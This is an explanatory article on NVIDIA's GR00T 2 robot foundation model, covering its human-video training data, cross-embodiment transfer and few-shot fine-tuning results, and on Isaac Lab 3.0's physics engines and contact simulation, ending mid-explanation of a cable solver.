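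The open Video to Data workflow goes a step further by turning human video into simulated robot demonstrations, according to Docca. NVIDIA has set researchers a challenge to improve it. To convert the cable video, the workflow would have to recover the movement of the hand and plug, rebuild the scene in a simulator and find commands that make a simulated robot produce the same result. The resulting demonstration would include the motor commands that the original video lacked. The simulator would also help expose errors, since a robot that grips the plug in the wrong place will usually drop it. Docca gives no figures for how often the conversion works or how well the demonstrations train a physical robot, so the workflow's value is hard to judge.

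### What went into GR00T 2

According to 易, NVIDIA pretrained GR00T 2 on roughly 436,500 hours of recordings of people and robots:

| Source | Hours | Share | What it records about movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egocentric human video | about 403,000 | 92% | No motor commands; hand positions where software has tracked them |
| Handheld grippers | about 10,000 | 2% | Position of the gripper and opening of its jaws |
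| Teleoperated robots | 23,500 | 5% | A robot's motor commands, matched to its camera images |

It is unclear how much of the human video trained GR00T 2 through tracked hands and how much through video prediction alone.

Training draws small samples from the recordings again and again, and developers decide how often to draw from each source, so human video's 92% share of the recordings doesn't show how much it influenced the model. *Gravis* (2026), a paper on another world action model, describes a similar collection of about 267,000 hours of human video, 82,000 hours with handheld grippers and 22,000 hours of robot demonstrations. Its developers drew from the sources in proportion to their hours. *EgoWAM* (2026) instead describes using 32 robot samples and 32 human samples in every training step, regardless of how many hours of each exist.

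For GR00T 2, these two rules would produce very different models. In a batch of 64 samples, drawing in proportion to hours would include about 59 from human video and three or four from teleoperation. Drawing equally from those two sources would use each hour of teleoperation about 17 times as often as each hour of human video. 易 gives the hours but not the sampling weights.

Training in stages can give a small dataset even more influence. Zheng and colleagues pretrained their model on 20,854 hours of human video, then trained it on matched recordings of people and robots doing similar tasks in front of similarly placed cameras. These recordings included about 50 hours of people and 4 hours of robots, together equal to 0.3% of the pretraining hours. But the batch sizes and step counts in the paper imply that the model processed one eighth as many samples in this stage as in pretraining. Because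 the matched recordings came second, they could also adjust what the model had already learned from the human video.

### Does more human video make a better robot?

NVIDIA tested the effect of training GR00T 2 on more human video. Average progress on 72 tasks with physical robots rose from 50% to 70%, according to 易, who describes the experiment as controlled.

That is a large gain on a broad set of tasks. It is unlikely to be due to chance, even if the robots attempted each task only once, because averaging over 72 tasks removes most of the luck. But 易 doesn't give the amounts of video compared, the number of attempts or the conditions that NVIDIA held fixed, so the result is hard to use. A developer deciding whether to pay for more recording would want to know how much each doubling of the video added, which would be about 6 points if the 20-point gain came from ten times as much video,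 but about 3 if it came from a hundred times as much.

Some of the gain may also come from extra computation if NVIDIA trained for more steps on the larger dataset. If it kept the number of steps constant, the extra video helped even though it replaced other samples.

The earlier experiment by Zheng and colleagues is much better documented. They pretrained versions of a VLA on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of human video, then trained each directly on the test tasks, leaving out the matched recordings. The tests used a Galaxea R1Pro humanoid with Sharpa hands and five tasks: rolling up a shirt, sorting cards, moving fruit with tongs, unscrewing bottle caps and transferring liquid with a syringe. They generally trained each policy twice from different random starts and gave each version ten attempts at most tasks. Average task completion, a progress score, rose from 0.30 with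 1,000 hours to 0.71 with 20,000.

They also measured how well each model predicted the hand movements in human videos that it hadn't seen. The error *L* fell in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of the amount of data *D*:

*L* = 0.024 − 0.003 ln *D*

The paper gives *D* in hours, but that can't be right, because the formula would then produce a negative squared error above about 3,000 hours. The formula works if *D* is in thousands of hours, and the error then falls from 0.024 to 0.015 over the range tested. With either unit, each doubling of the data reduces the error by about 0.002.

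NVIDIA promoted this in April as the "first-ever dexterity scaling law", and Zheng and colleagues found no evidence of diminishing returns. That is true for each doubling of the data, but the returns from each added hour diminish quickly. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 hours takes ten times as much new video as going from 1,000 to 2,000 and reduces the error by the same amount. The fit is based on five dataset sizes, and the researchers don't extrapolate beyond them. GR00T 2's human video dataset is about 19 times as large as the biggest of the five.

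A smooth fall in prediction error doesn't guarantee a smooth rise in success, either. The error of XPENG's IronMind also fell roughly in line with the logarithm of its training hours. Yet on six difficult tasks with a physical humanoid, its success rate stayed at or below 11.7% with up to 5,000 hours of data, then jumped to 55.0% at 10,000. This may be partly because an attempt counts as a success only if the robot completes every step. A robot that completes each step of a five-step task 60% of the time will finish the whole task in 8% of attempts; at 90% a step, it will finish in 59%. A progress score, like those for GR00T 2 and EgoScale, would show a more gradual improvement. IronMind's 10,000 hours also mix human video with recordings from other robots, so the jump isn't evidence for human video alone.

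Together, the 41-point gain in EgoScale and the 20-point gain for GR00T 2 are fairly strong evidence that more human video helps. The smaller gain for GR00T 2 doesn't show that the benefit is running out, because the experiments are too different to compare. Most of the EgoScale tasks came with 100 teleoperated demonstrations each, the two models have different designs, and the task sets don't match.

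### The 100,000 hours that NVIDIA released

NVIDIA has publicly released part of its human video. Docca says that GR00T 2's training data included 100,000 hours of it, so other researchers can examine up to a quarter of the human video used to train the model. According to O'Shei, the released dataset is called Human-1M and comes from an internal collection of a million hours. If so, NVIDIA has withheld about 900,000 hours and trained GR00T 2 on less than half of the collection.

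The recordings combine egocentric video with continuous head and hand tracking and language descriptions, so developers can use them for video prediction or as a source of approximate movements. Recording 100,000 hours would take 50 people 2,000 hours each.

Datasets of this kind have grown very fast. Hoque, Huang and colleagues (2025) described *EgoDex*, which has 829 hours of hand-tracked video recorded with Apple's Vision Pro headset, as the largest and most diverse dataset of dexterous human manipulation at the time. NVIDIA's release is about 120 times as long, though it wasn't the first of its size. *Ep#102* (Paxton, 2026), a robotics podcast episode from early September, introduces an open dataset from the company Lightwheel that also contains 100,000 hours.

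Much less is known about the people in NVIDIA's recordings. O'Shei describes the sensors but not who wore them, where those people worked, whether NVIDIA paid them or what they agreed to. Docca's announcement doesn't cover these points either. The EgoHand paper describes some of its own footage as licensed, but a license concerns the right to use a recording and doesn't establish what the people in it consented to.

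Other publishers have been more explicit. Humaid says that the trained operators who wore the cameras for its far smaller dataset, *EgoViz-120* (2026), consented to both recording and public release. It also ran automatic face blurring on all the footage, including people in the background.

Those details matter more for egocentric video than for most robot data. A head camera in a home or workshop can pick up visitors, family photographs, letters and computer screens, and nobody can recall copies that others have downloaded. Before building on Human-1M, a company should check the terms of consent separately from the licence.

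### Can human video replace robot data?

In April NVIDIA presented GR00T N1.7 as proof that a robot's dexterity could improve "without mass teleoperation", but GR00T 2 was trained on 23,500 hours of teleoperation. That is more than all the human video behind N1.7 and several times the few thousand hours of teleoperation that NVIDIA said N1.6 had used. Robot data is a small share of GR00T 2's training data only because the amount of human video grew much more. Gravis used nearly the same amount of robot data as GR00T 2.

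A stricter test is to leave robot data out of pretraining altogether. Le Fil Robotique's *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) describes a world action model pretrained only on 50,000 hours of human video. After post-training on robot data, the model succeeded in 92.08% of attempts on one version of RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark, and 68.88% on a version with randomised scenes. Pretraining can therefore work without robot data, at least for simulated tasks, though the model still needed that data in post-training before it could control a robot.

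The same holds for the other systems. IronMind's developers post-trained it on teleoperated demonstrations from the target robot. EgoScale's matched set included only 4 hours of robot recordings, but models that skipped this stage of training failed when the robot had just one demonstration of a new task. Zheng and colleagues conclude that human video doesn't replace robot data but makes it much more effective. 易 notes that GR00T 2 also needs some general movement data from the target robot, even when people have supplied all the demonstrations of a particular task.

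Human video can supply variety, such as thousands of kinds of plugs, rooms and ways of holding things, which would be very expensive to record with robots. The model learns to control a particular set of motors from robot data, which doesn't have to cover every task. The evidence supports replacing many task-specific demonstrations with human video, but not replacing all robot data.

The 72-task experiment can't show how much robot data a model like GR00T 2 needs, because NVIDIA varied the human video instead. A more useful experiment would keep all 403,000 hours of human video and cut the teleoperation from 23,500 hours to 10,000, then 1,000, then none. If progress hardly changed until the teleoperation was removed entirely, most of that expensive recording would be unnecessary.

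## Moving skills between robot bodies and learning a task from a few demonstrations

NVIDIA trained GR00T 2 on the 23,500 hours of teleoperation before anyone had a particular job for the model. A laboratory or factory that adopts it will want to know how much more recording each new job takes, and whether the recordings can show a person doing the job or must show the robot doing it.

A YAM arm performs a task *zero-shot* if, for example, it plugs in an Ethernet cable from a written instruction when nobody has ever recorded a YAM arm doing so. In *few-shot* learning, an operator steers the arm through the task a handful of times and developers train the model briefly on the recordings. In *cross-embodiment transfer*, the recordings show a different body doing the task, such as a technician's hands, and the arm has to do it with its own joints and gripper.

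NVIDIA's success rates for learning from five demonstrations and for learning from people come from separate experiments. Five demonstrations per task gave an average success rate of 95% on short tasks, while demonstrations by people gave 65% on one laboratory task. Neither experiment shows that five recordings of a person are enough for a robot to succeed 95% of the time. Headlines about GR00T 2 tend to combine the two. Maldonado (2026), in *Nvidia abre el software de GR00T 2 para robots en diciembre*, writes that the model learns tasks from five human demonstrations and transfers them to another robot body. The full headline of Le Fil Robotique's *NVIDIA GR00T 2 transfère des compétences humaines aux robots* (2026) also combines human skills with "only five demonstrations".

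### How X-Adapt works

X-Adapt is NVIDIA's method for training a robot on demonstrations from another body. According to 网易's *英伟达机器人开源撞上Fable 5.2发布！Jim Fan：不是寒冬是夏天* (2026), researchers recorded the demonstrations with motion-capture equipment, handheld UMI grippers and DexUMI, an exoskeleton that fits over a person's hand. In the DexUMI experiment, a person made banana yogurt and scooped cereal. After developers trained the model further on those recordings, a robot with dexterous hands made the same breakfast, without any teleoperated recordings of the task. The article gives no success rate.

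The method relies on combining two sets of recordings. For a task such as lining a laboratory funnel with filter paper, the model has these to learn from:

| Who or what is moving | Other tasks | Lining the funnel |
|---|---|---|
| People | Recordings | Recordings |
| The target robot | Recordings | None |

The recordings of people show that the paper must end up open, seated in the cone and wet. The robot's recordings of other tasks show which motor commands produce which changes in its camera images. Because GR00T 2 predicts the scene and the movements together, it can in principle predict the paper settling into the funnel and produce the commands for the robot's own hands to do this. But it may fail to turn the prediction into working commands, since Zhao and colleagues found world action models whose forecasts contained usable plans that the robots couldn't carry out.

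NetEase (网易) explains that when motion capture and handheld grippers are used to collect data, the target robot still supplies data unrelated to the task. From this data, the model learns how the robot is built, how it moves and which commands it accepts.

Even a change of gripper matters, as the cable task shows. Suppose the handheld gripper's jaws reach 12 centimetres beyond the wrist and the YAM's reach 15. The plug has caught, so the technician tilts it by 10 degrees while keeping its tip in place. Her wrist has to move sideways by 12 × sin 10°, or about 2.1 centimetres, while the YAM's wrist would have to move by 15 × sin 10°, or about 2.6 centimetres. If the arm copied her wrist exactly, the tip of the plug would end up about 5 millimetres out of place.

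Engineers can correct a known difference in length with geometry, but it is much harder to describe how far the YAM's jaws flex when they squeeze, how a motor responds to a very small command, or how the socket looks from the robot's cameras. Recordings of the robot handling other objects contain much of this information, so the recordings don't have to show a cable.

NVIDIA didn't say in its announcement how much of this general data X-Adapt needs. DreamZero adapted to a new robot body with 30 minutes of play data, and Google DeepMind says Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 needs a few hours. Both figures are for a body the model had never controlled, whereas NVIDIA's transfer experiments used a task the robot had never done, and GR00T 2 may well have been pretrained on data from the same robots. A company with an unusual robot would have to teach the model to control the body as well as do the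 task, and the transfer results don't show how much data that would take.

The recordings of robots and handheld grippers evidently contribute a lot. 网易 reports that in the 72-task experiment on human video, NVIDIA trained versions of the model on none of the video, 1%, 10% and all of it. The lowest result, 50% progress, therefore came from the version that had no egocentric human video in this training. Adding the whole collection raised progress by 20 points.

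The Chinese company Galbot claims to need even less. 北京日报's *北京具身智能迈入全身协同新范式* (2026), a newspaper report on a visit to the company, says its WAM-TTT method works from a few videos of people, which anyone can film on a phone, without robot data or movement labels. But the report describes transferring skills the robot has already mastered to new surroundings, such as a different shop. That is easier than learning to line a funnel for the first time. The report gives no success rates.

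### The funnel and the toy truck

For the laboratory test, researchers wearing motion-capture equipment demonstrated how to put filter paper in a funnel and wet it. Dexter, a robot with two five-fingered hands, then attempted the same task, for which NVIDIA had collected no teleoperated demonstrations. According to 网易, Dexter succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts (65%).

The robot learned the funnel task by observing only people, as Antipov (2026) says in *Купил RTX 5090, откинулся в кресле и смотришь, как андроид работает*, but Dexter's general movement data came from the robot.

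Twenty attempts leave plenty of room for luck. A standard way to measure this is the Wilson confidence interval. For a success rate *p* in *n* attempts, its limits are:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 95% confidence (*z* = 1.96), with *p* = 0.65 and *n* = 20, the interval runs from 43% to 82%. Dexter might therefore succeed at this task less than half the time, or as often as four times in five. If NVIDIA had made 100 attempts, as it did for each toy when it tested repeated assembly under a reasoning model, the same 65% would have given an interval of 55% to 74%.

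The interval also accounts only for chance variation between attempts made under the same conditions. It doesn't apply to attempts with a taller funnel, stiffer paper or a wet bench.

A comparison without demonstrations would have been useful here. In NVIDIA's 50-task test, the model averaged 40% without them. The funnel task is probably harder than most of those tasks, in which case the recordings of people account for most of the result. But if Dexter could already line the funnel in a third of its attempts, the recordings contributed only about half of the result. NVIDIA could measure their contribution directly by running the same 20 attempts before and after training on them. A third run, after training on an equal number of teleoperated recordings, would show how much performance is lost when the demonstrations come from a human body instead of the robot's.

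In the toy-truck experiment, researchers recorded themselves assembling a toy dump truck with a handheld UMI gripper. A YAM arm, whose gripper has a different shape, then had to build it. According to 网易, the YAM completed the whole assembly, which took up to about four minutes, in 60% of attempts. 网易 doesn't say how many attempts there were. Ten attempts would give an interval of 31% to 83%, and twenty would give 39% to 78%. The 65% and 60% results therefore don't show that motion capture works better than a handheld gripper, especially as the tasks are different.

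A 60% success rate is better than it sounds for a job that long, because if the assembly has ten steps that must all succeed, each step must succeed about 95% of the time. Antipov reports a similar rate, 65%, for assembling a toy truck with Sharpa hands. If that was the same truck, and the Sharpa hands learned from their own demonstrations, then much of the YAM's failure rate would come from the difficulty of the job and little from the change of body. Antipov confirms neither condition, so this is only weak evidence.

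NVIDIA used the same kind of transfer to sort and toss objects from a conveyor belt and to take apart a control panel. NetEase (网易) gives no success rates for these tasks.

Le Fil Robotique says success rates of 60% to 65% fall far short of what a production line requires. That is clearly right for a line that can't stop, but a laboratory might tolerate these rates if the robot can try again. If the attempts were independent, a 65% chance of success would rise to 88% over two tries and 96% over three. But the robot would have to notice that it had failed, and someone might have to replace the torn or soaked paper. The attempts are also unlikely to be fully independent, because a robot that misjudges the width of a funnel on its first try will probably misjudge it again.

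Transferring skills between robots is also different from running one family of models on several of them. Antipov reports that the Unitree G1 humanoid, running the two-billion-parameter GR00T 2 Turbo, handed out popcorn in all 48 attempts and cleared varied objects from a table with 93% success. These results show that the small model can be reliable in a particular setting, but not that the G1 learned either skill from another robot.

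### The 50-task test

NVIDIA measured zero-shot and few-shot performance in a test that NetEase calls Dexter-50. It consists of 50 tasks that, according to NetEase, the target robot had not performed before. The average success rate was 40% with no demonstrations, 71% after training on one demonstration per task, and 95% after training on five.

A single demonstration thus cut the failure rate by about half, from 60% of attempts to 29%, and four more cut it to 5%. Luck can't explain gaps this large, because even with only two attempts per task, or 100 in total, the 95% confidence interval for the zero-shot figure would extend about 10 points either way.

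Reports differ on whether humans or robots performed the demonstrations. Maldonado calls them human demonstrations. 网易 calls them robot demonstrations and presents the test separately from the transfer experiments. 易 and Le Fil Robotique both describe the recordings as less than three minutes of robot data. Docca doesn't specify.

The robot almost certainly performed the demonstrations, most likely with a person steering it. That would also explain the word "human", because in teleoperation a person does the demonstrating even though the robot's hands do the moving. Teaching the robot a job this way requires the robot itself, a way of steering it and a scene it can work in. The 95% result doesn't show that the model can learn a job from five videos of a worker doing it.

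The demonstrations were also short. Five of them took less than three minutes in total, or under 36 seconds each on average, so the test must have consisted mainly of brief jobs. The truck assembly takes four minutes, so five demonstrations of it could take 20 minutes to record, and the robot would have many more chances to fail in each attempt.

A robot with an average success rate of 95% can also do much worse at some tasks than at others. It could succeed 95% of the time at each of 50 tasks, or every time at 45 of them and half the time at the other five. A buyer with one job in mind therefore needs the success rate for a similar job.

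### What it means to complete 40 of 50 tasks

Docca also writes that GR00T 2 completed 40 of the 50 tasks (80%) "at least once" without task-specific demonstrations. The 40% average is a separate figure, based on attempts rather than tasks.

The robot succeeded in 40% of its attempts across 50 tasks but never succeeded on ten of them. If both figures come from the same runs, with the same number of attempts at every task, its average success rate on the other 40 tasks would be 50% (40% × 50 ÷ 40).

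NVIDIA must also have tried each task at least twice. With one attempt per task, completing 40 tasks would have given an average success rate of 80%. With two, the figures fit only if the robot succeeded exactly once at each of the 40 tasks. That would be a strange coincidence, so NVIDIA probably made more than two attempts.

The number of attempts matters because an "at least once" count goes up with practice runs, even if the robot doesn't improve. If a robot succeeds at a task with probability *p*, its chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is:

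1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For *p* = 0.1, the formula gives 10% for one attempt, 41% for five and 88% for twenty. The table below applies it to two imaginary robots that both succeed about 40% of the time on average. One is equally good at all 50 tasks, while the other succeeds 63% of the time at 30 tasks and 5% of the time at the remaining 20.

| Attempts per task | Expected tasks completed at least once: equally good at all | Expected tasks completed at least once: good at 30, poor at 20 |
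|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 32 | 28 |
| 5 | 46 | 34 |
| 10 | 50 | 38 |
| 20 | 50 | 43 |

The uneven robot's count rises from 20 tasks to 43 even though the robot gets no better. So we can't tell much about how dependable GR00T 2 is from "40 of 50" without knowing the number of attempts. The figure does show that the model's zero-shot successes weren't confined to a few easy tasks. This matters to developers who want to improve the model by reinforcement learning, which needs an occasional success to reward.

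The results for the ten tasks with no successes are ambiguous for the same reason. A robot with a 10% chance of success on each attempt will fail five times in a row 59% of the time, and ten times in a row 35% of the time. The robot may therefore be able to do some of those tasks occasionally, but not reliably.

Visual markers, like demonstrations, can improve poor zero-shot performance. Le Fil Robotique reports that success on short tasks rose from 40% to 92% when markers showed a YAM arm where to grasp an object and where to put it. This suggests that the arm could make the movements but often failed to identify the object or place in the instruction. Marking two points on an image is far quicker than recording five demonstrations, but it should help less when the movement itself is difficult, such as wiggling a tight plug into place.

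### What fine-tuning costs

NVIDIA can adapt GR00T 2 to a task from five demonstrations in about 30 minutes on one RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card. NetEase identifies the method as LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of *fine-tuning*, which means further training a model on a relatively small set of examples.

A neural network's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning changes every number in a matrix *W*. LoRA leaves *W* alone and trains two much thinner matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product it adds:

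*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* is 4,096 by 16 and *A* is 16 by 4,096, developers train only about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many. This saves memory because training requires several extra values for each number it changes. Training so few weights may also help the model keep its general abilities when developers are training on three minutes of recordings.

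The choice of card, an RTX 5090 with 32 gigabytes of memory, gives a clue to GR00T 2's size. A model with 14 billion parameters takes up 28 gigabytes in the usual 16-bit format, which leaves little room for training. One with 64 billion parameters, like the largest Cosmos 3 model, would fill the card even at 4 bits per weight. If NVIDIA fine-tuned the full model rather than Turbo, GR00T 2 is probably closer in size to Flex-π or FLUX 3 Action, which have 6 or 7 billion parameters.

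Half an hour on such a card costs very little, since at its rated power of 575 watts it would use about 0.3 kilowatt-hours of electricity. Le Fil Robotique argues that this low cost matters more than the 95% score, because a company that installs robots could adapt the model without a computer cluster. That seems right for small firms, although they would still have to pay for the robot, the teleoperation equipment and staff time. Checking the result could easily take longer than recording the demonstrations. Twenty test attempts of 36 seconds, with a minute to reset the scene after each, would take 32 minutes.

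The saving in human labour is also real. Zheng and colleagues mostly used 100 teleoperated demonstrations per task. Their tasks were probably harder than the average Dexter-50 task, though, so the twentyfold difference overstates the progress.

网易 writes that the 30 minutes of fine-tuning adapt the model to the task in question. If NVIDIA adapted GR00T 2 to each task separately, the full test took about 25 hours of computing and produced 50 sets of LoRA weights. A robot with several jobs would then need to load the right set for each one, unless its developers trained a single set on all of them. The 95% average doesn't show whether a single set could do all 50 tasks equally well.

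Generalist AI, an American company, has a model called GEN-1.5 with a mode that lets a robot imitate a task without fine-tuning. The robot receives a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds along with its current camera images. Le Fil Robotique reports an average success rate of 59% on ten short tasks, such as unscrewing a jar and stacking cups. With five minutes of data per task and ten small updates to the model's weights, the average rises to 83%.

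GR00T 2's success rates of 71% after one demonstration and 95% after five are higher than GEN-1.5's 59%, but the two companies used different robots and tasks. GEN-1.5 can start work as soon as the demonstration ends, while GR00T 2 first needs half an hour of fine-tuning. That could make GEN-1.5 more useful for a job that changes several times a day, provided that failures do little harm. The fine-tuning time hardly matters for a job that stays the same for months.

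It would matter much more if the adapted model worked only on the scene in its demonstrations. Five recordings of a cup in the same spot could teach a robot little more than a fixed path to that spot, and it would score well as long as nobody moved the cup. The reported averages don't include how far NVIDIA moved the objects between demonstration and test, or whether it changed the lighting or swapped in similar objects. Antipov cautions that the percentages don't prove reliability in arbitrary household conditions. A fairly easy test would be to record five demonstrations in one room and count the failures in another.

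## Isaac Lab 3.0 and its physics engines

Simulation makes it easy to test a robot with a cup in a hundred different positions, which is slow to do in a laboratory. Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's software for this, relies on several other products whose names are easy to confuse.

Isaac Lab is the learning framework. A developer uses it to define a task, such as plugging in the grey cable, by specifying which robot and objects are in the scene, what the policy can observe, what earns a reward and when an attempt ends. Isaac Sim is a much larger application for building simulated worlds, producing realistic images of them and testing a robot's software. PhysX and Newton are the physics engines, which calculate how everything in the scene moves. PhysX is NVIDIA's own engine, while Disney Research, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA maintain Newton as an open-source project, according to NVIDIA's *Newton Physics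 Backend*.

Mittal and colleagues originally built Isaac Lab on Isaac Sim, with PhysX for physics and NVIDIA's RTX technology for rendering images. Since version 3.0, only some installations use Isaac Sim, though NVIDIA's product page still describes Isaac Lab as "built on top of Isaac Sim".

### One training step with 4,096 robots

A developer might train the YAM arm on the cable task in 4,096 copies of the scene on one GPU, a chip that does many similar calculations at once. Isaac Lab stores the data for all the copies together in arrays. If each arm has seven motors, the joint positions form a table with 4,096 rows and seven columns, and a single operation can update every row.

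The policy turns all 4,096 sets of observations into 4,096 sets of motor commands in one pass through the network. The physics engine then moves every scene forward, using shorter time steps than the policy because contact changes quickly. With 120 physics steps and 30 decisions a second, for example, the engine takes four steps for each decision.

Next, Isaac Lab reads the simulated sensors. Drawing 4,096 camera images separately would be slow, so it uses *tiled rendering*, which combines the views into one large image. The tiles form a 64 by 64 grid, so if each view is 100 by 100 pixels, the combined image is 6,400 pixels wide and high.

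The reward is simple arithmetic on the same arrays. A developer might choose

*r* = *s* − 0.1*d*

where *s* is 1 if the plug is seated and 0 otherwise, and *d* is the distance from the plug to the socket in centimetres. The second term gives the policy some guidance before it has ever succeeded. Isaac Lab then resets the scenes in which the plug is seated, the arm has dropped the cable or time has run out. It might put 37 arms back at the start, with the socket in a slightly different place each time, while the other 4,059 carry on.

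After 24 such steps, the learning algorithm uses the 98,304 recorded decisions and their rewards to adjust the policy's weights. The cycle then repeats with the updated policy.

All of this happens in the GPU's memory. The colour images in this example are about 123 megabytes per step, and copying them to the main processor and back would take a lot of time. If the GPU makes ten decisions a second for each arm, the 4,096 arms together gain about 23 minutes of practice every second.

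### What version 3.0 changed

In version 3.0, a developer can describe a task once and choose the engine when starting training, by adding "physics=physx" or "physics=newton_mjwarp" to the command. According to NVIDIA's *Migrating to Isaac Lab 3.0*, when the developer's code uses an "articulation", a body with joints such as an arm, Isaac Lab loads the version written for the chosen engine. The task still needs suitable settings for each engine. In June, trying to start a task on Newton without them produced an error.

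Developers can also choose the renderer, the program that draws the camera images. The options include Isaac Sim's RTX renderer, a separately installed version of it called OVRTX, and one that comes with Newton and favours speed over realism. NVIDIA's 17 June release notes, *Isaac Lab 3.0 Beta 2*, describe an additional stage that imitates how a real camera turns light into an ordinary picture. Not every engine works with every renderer, and the software now rejects unsupported combinations with a clearer message.

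Isaac Lab 3.0 also uses Warp, NVIDIA's tool for writing GPU programs in Python, which changes how developers reset simulated robots. When 37 of 4,096 arms need a reset, older code typically passes a list of 37 row numbers and a table of 37 new positions. The next reset may involve 52 arms, so the computer has to set aside a different amount of memory. With Warp, the developer passes a full table of positions and a mask, which is a list of 4,096 true-or-false values marking the arms to reset. Both are always the same size. NVIDIA's *Isaac Lab 3.0 Beta* says that this reduces memory allocation during training and should improve performance.

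The same overhaul changed the order of the numbers in a quaternion, the set of four numbers that Isaac Lab uses to describe an object's orientation. The number called *w* used to come first and now comes last, as it does in PhysX, Newton and Warp, which avoids repeated conversions. Old code that still uses the previous order could set orientations incorrectly. For example, an upright robot has the orientation (1, 0, 0, 0) in the old order. In the new order, these numbers mean half a turn about a horizontal axis, so the robot would start upside down.

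Developers who use Newton no longer need to install Isaac Sim. According to NVIDIA's *Physics Backends*, Newton needs it only for one of the available viewers, while ordinary PhysX can't run without it. The smaller installation should be easier to set up on a rented cluster, where a viewer isn't needed. NVIDIA is working on a version of PhysX that runs without Isaac Sim, but in June it called this version highly experimental and advised against general use.

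Setting up the scene is another slow part of the work, and NVIDIA wants AI agents to do more of it. Docca says that in 3.0 researchers can have agents build training environments from simulation-ready assets, which are 3D models with physical properties. 凤凰网 reported in October that NVIDIA's library of these contains more than 2,000 robot and factory assets. In September, NVIDIA described agents that inspect a 3D scene and add the data a simulator needs. NVIDIA also publishes "skills", which are packaged instructions for coding agents. Its *Release notes* list one for Isaac Sim 6.2.0 that converts scenes from PhysX to Newton.

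Agents could save days of tedious work here, but a person or another program still has to check the physics. If a socket has the wrong friction, the simulator gives no error message, and the policy learns to push incorrectly.

NVIDIA expanded Newton's role considerably between the betas and the final release. The first beta's connection to Newton focused on one solver, according to NVIDIA's *Newton Physics Integration*, and the tested tasks were mostly classic exercises and walking on flat ground. The second beta added rough terrain, more sensors, deformable objects and more solvers. NVIDIA then expected the final release in one or two months, but it took about four. In November the product page also listed a solver for particles such as sand, and a library for improving pretrained models like GR00T by reinforcement learning.

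### Why contact is hard to calculate

An arm waving in empty air is fairly easy to simulate. The difficulty begins when the plug touches the socket.

Consider the tip of the plug moving straight towards the socket's rim. Let *φ* be the gap between them, *v* the speed at which the gap is growing (negative if it is closing), *m* the moving mass, *h* the length of the time step and *λ* the contact force. Leaving out all other forces, the engine has to find a force and an end state, marked with a dash, that satisfy:

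*v*′ = *v* + *hλ*/*m*

*φ*′ = *φ* + *hv*′

*φ*′ ≥ 0, *λ* ≥ 0, *φ*′*λ* = 0

The conditions in the last line mean that the objects can't overlap, contact can push but not pull, and there is a force only if the objects touch.

Suppose the mass is 0.1 kilograms, the gap is 0.05 millimetres and the tip is approaching at 10 millimetres a second. Without a contact force, the tip would travel 0.1 millimetres in a step of 0.01 seconds and end up 0.05 millimetres inside the rim. A contact force of 0.05 newtons halves its speed, so it ends the step just touching the rim.

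Friction adds a sideways force of up to *μλ*, where the coefficient *μ* describes how rough the surfaces are. Each possible contact can then be open, sticking or sliding, so a plug with eight possible contact points has 3⁸, or 6,561, combinations of these states. Trying them all in thousands of scenes would take too much computation. The engine also can't handle each point separately, because a force at one point turns the plug and changes the force at the others.

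PhysX goes through the contacts one at a time, corrects each force using the latest values of the others, and repeats this for a limited number of passes. The default version of this method, Temporal Gauss-Seidel, is fast but doesn't check whether the forces across the whole scene have settled before it stops.

Newton is a collection of solvers, and the main one in Isaac Lab is MuJoCo-Warp, a GPU version of Google DeepMind's MuJoCo simulator. It treats contacts as slightly soft. This turns the search through thousands of combinations into the search for the lowest point of a smooth function. In simplified form, the solver looks for the accelerations *a* that minimise

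½(*a* − *a*₀)ᵀ*M*(*a* − *a*₀) + *s*(*a*)

where *a*₀ is the set of accelerations the objects would have without contact, *M* contains their masses, and *s* is a penalty that rises when the motion would push objects into each other. The solver stops when it is close enough to the minimum or reaches a limit on the number of rounds. The price of the softness is that objects can sink into each other a little. For a plug that jams when it is a millimetre out of place, the developer has to keep this overlap far below a millimetre.

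Because the methods differ, the same scene behaves differently in the two engines. NVIDIA's *Solver Comparison*, a guide for developers switching engines, warns that most tasks need retuning. PhysX merges contacts that are close together into patches, so with the same friction coefficient, a gripper can hold a cable more firmly in PhysX than in MuJoCo-Warp. NVIDIA expects developers to raise the coefficient when moving a manipulation task to MuJoCo-Warp. By default, PhysX also suppresses bounces below about half a metre a second. Newton's solvers don't, so a foot resting on flat ground may rattle.

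Fast movements can also cause missed collisions. At a metre per second and 60 simulation steps per second, a plug moves 1.7 centimetres per step and could jump through a thin panel without touching it. PhysX can check the whole path between the two positions. MuJoCo-Warp doesn't offer the same protection, so the developer has to shorten the steps. Dividing each step into four reduces the jump to about 4 millimetres but requires roughly four times as much physics calculation.

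Developers can switch engines by changing one word, without rewriting the task, but they still need to check it in the new engine. NVIDIA advises them to run a few copies and watch for jitter and overlapping objects before running thousands.

The differences can also help developers catch problems before they test on a physical robot, because a policy that has learned to exploit a quirk of one engine will often fail in the other. NVIDIA has transferred policies between PhysX and Newton in both directions, according to NVIDIA's *Newton Backend*, and has run a walking policy trained in Newton on a physical Unitree G1. These results are encouraging for walking, but inserting a plug into a socket requires much more precision than placing a foot on a floor.

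### Cables, cloth and hands

Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid plug. A cable divided into 100 points needs 300, and a cloth with 50 points along each side needs 7,500. A cable is also hard to simulate because it bends easily but hardly stretches. If the simulation makes it even slightly too long, it calculates a very large force pulling the cable back, and a simple method can overshoot further with every step until the cable flies apart.

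Newton's solver for such materials is Vertex Block Descent (VBD). It looks for the shape that best balances two things: each point tends to keep moving as before, and the material resists deformation. VBD adjusts one point at a time while its neighbours stay where they are. For a cable stretched along a line, with points of mass *m* joined by springs of stiffness *k* and natural length *L*, the best position for point *i* is:

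*x*ᵢ = [(*m*/*h*²)*y*ᵢ + *k*(*x*ᵢ₋₁ + *L*) + *k*(*x*ᵢ₊₁ − *L*)] / (*m*/*h*² + 2*k*)

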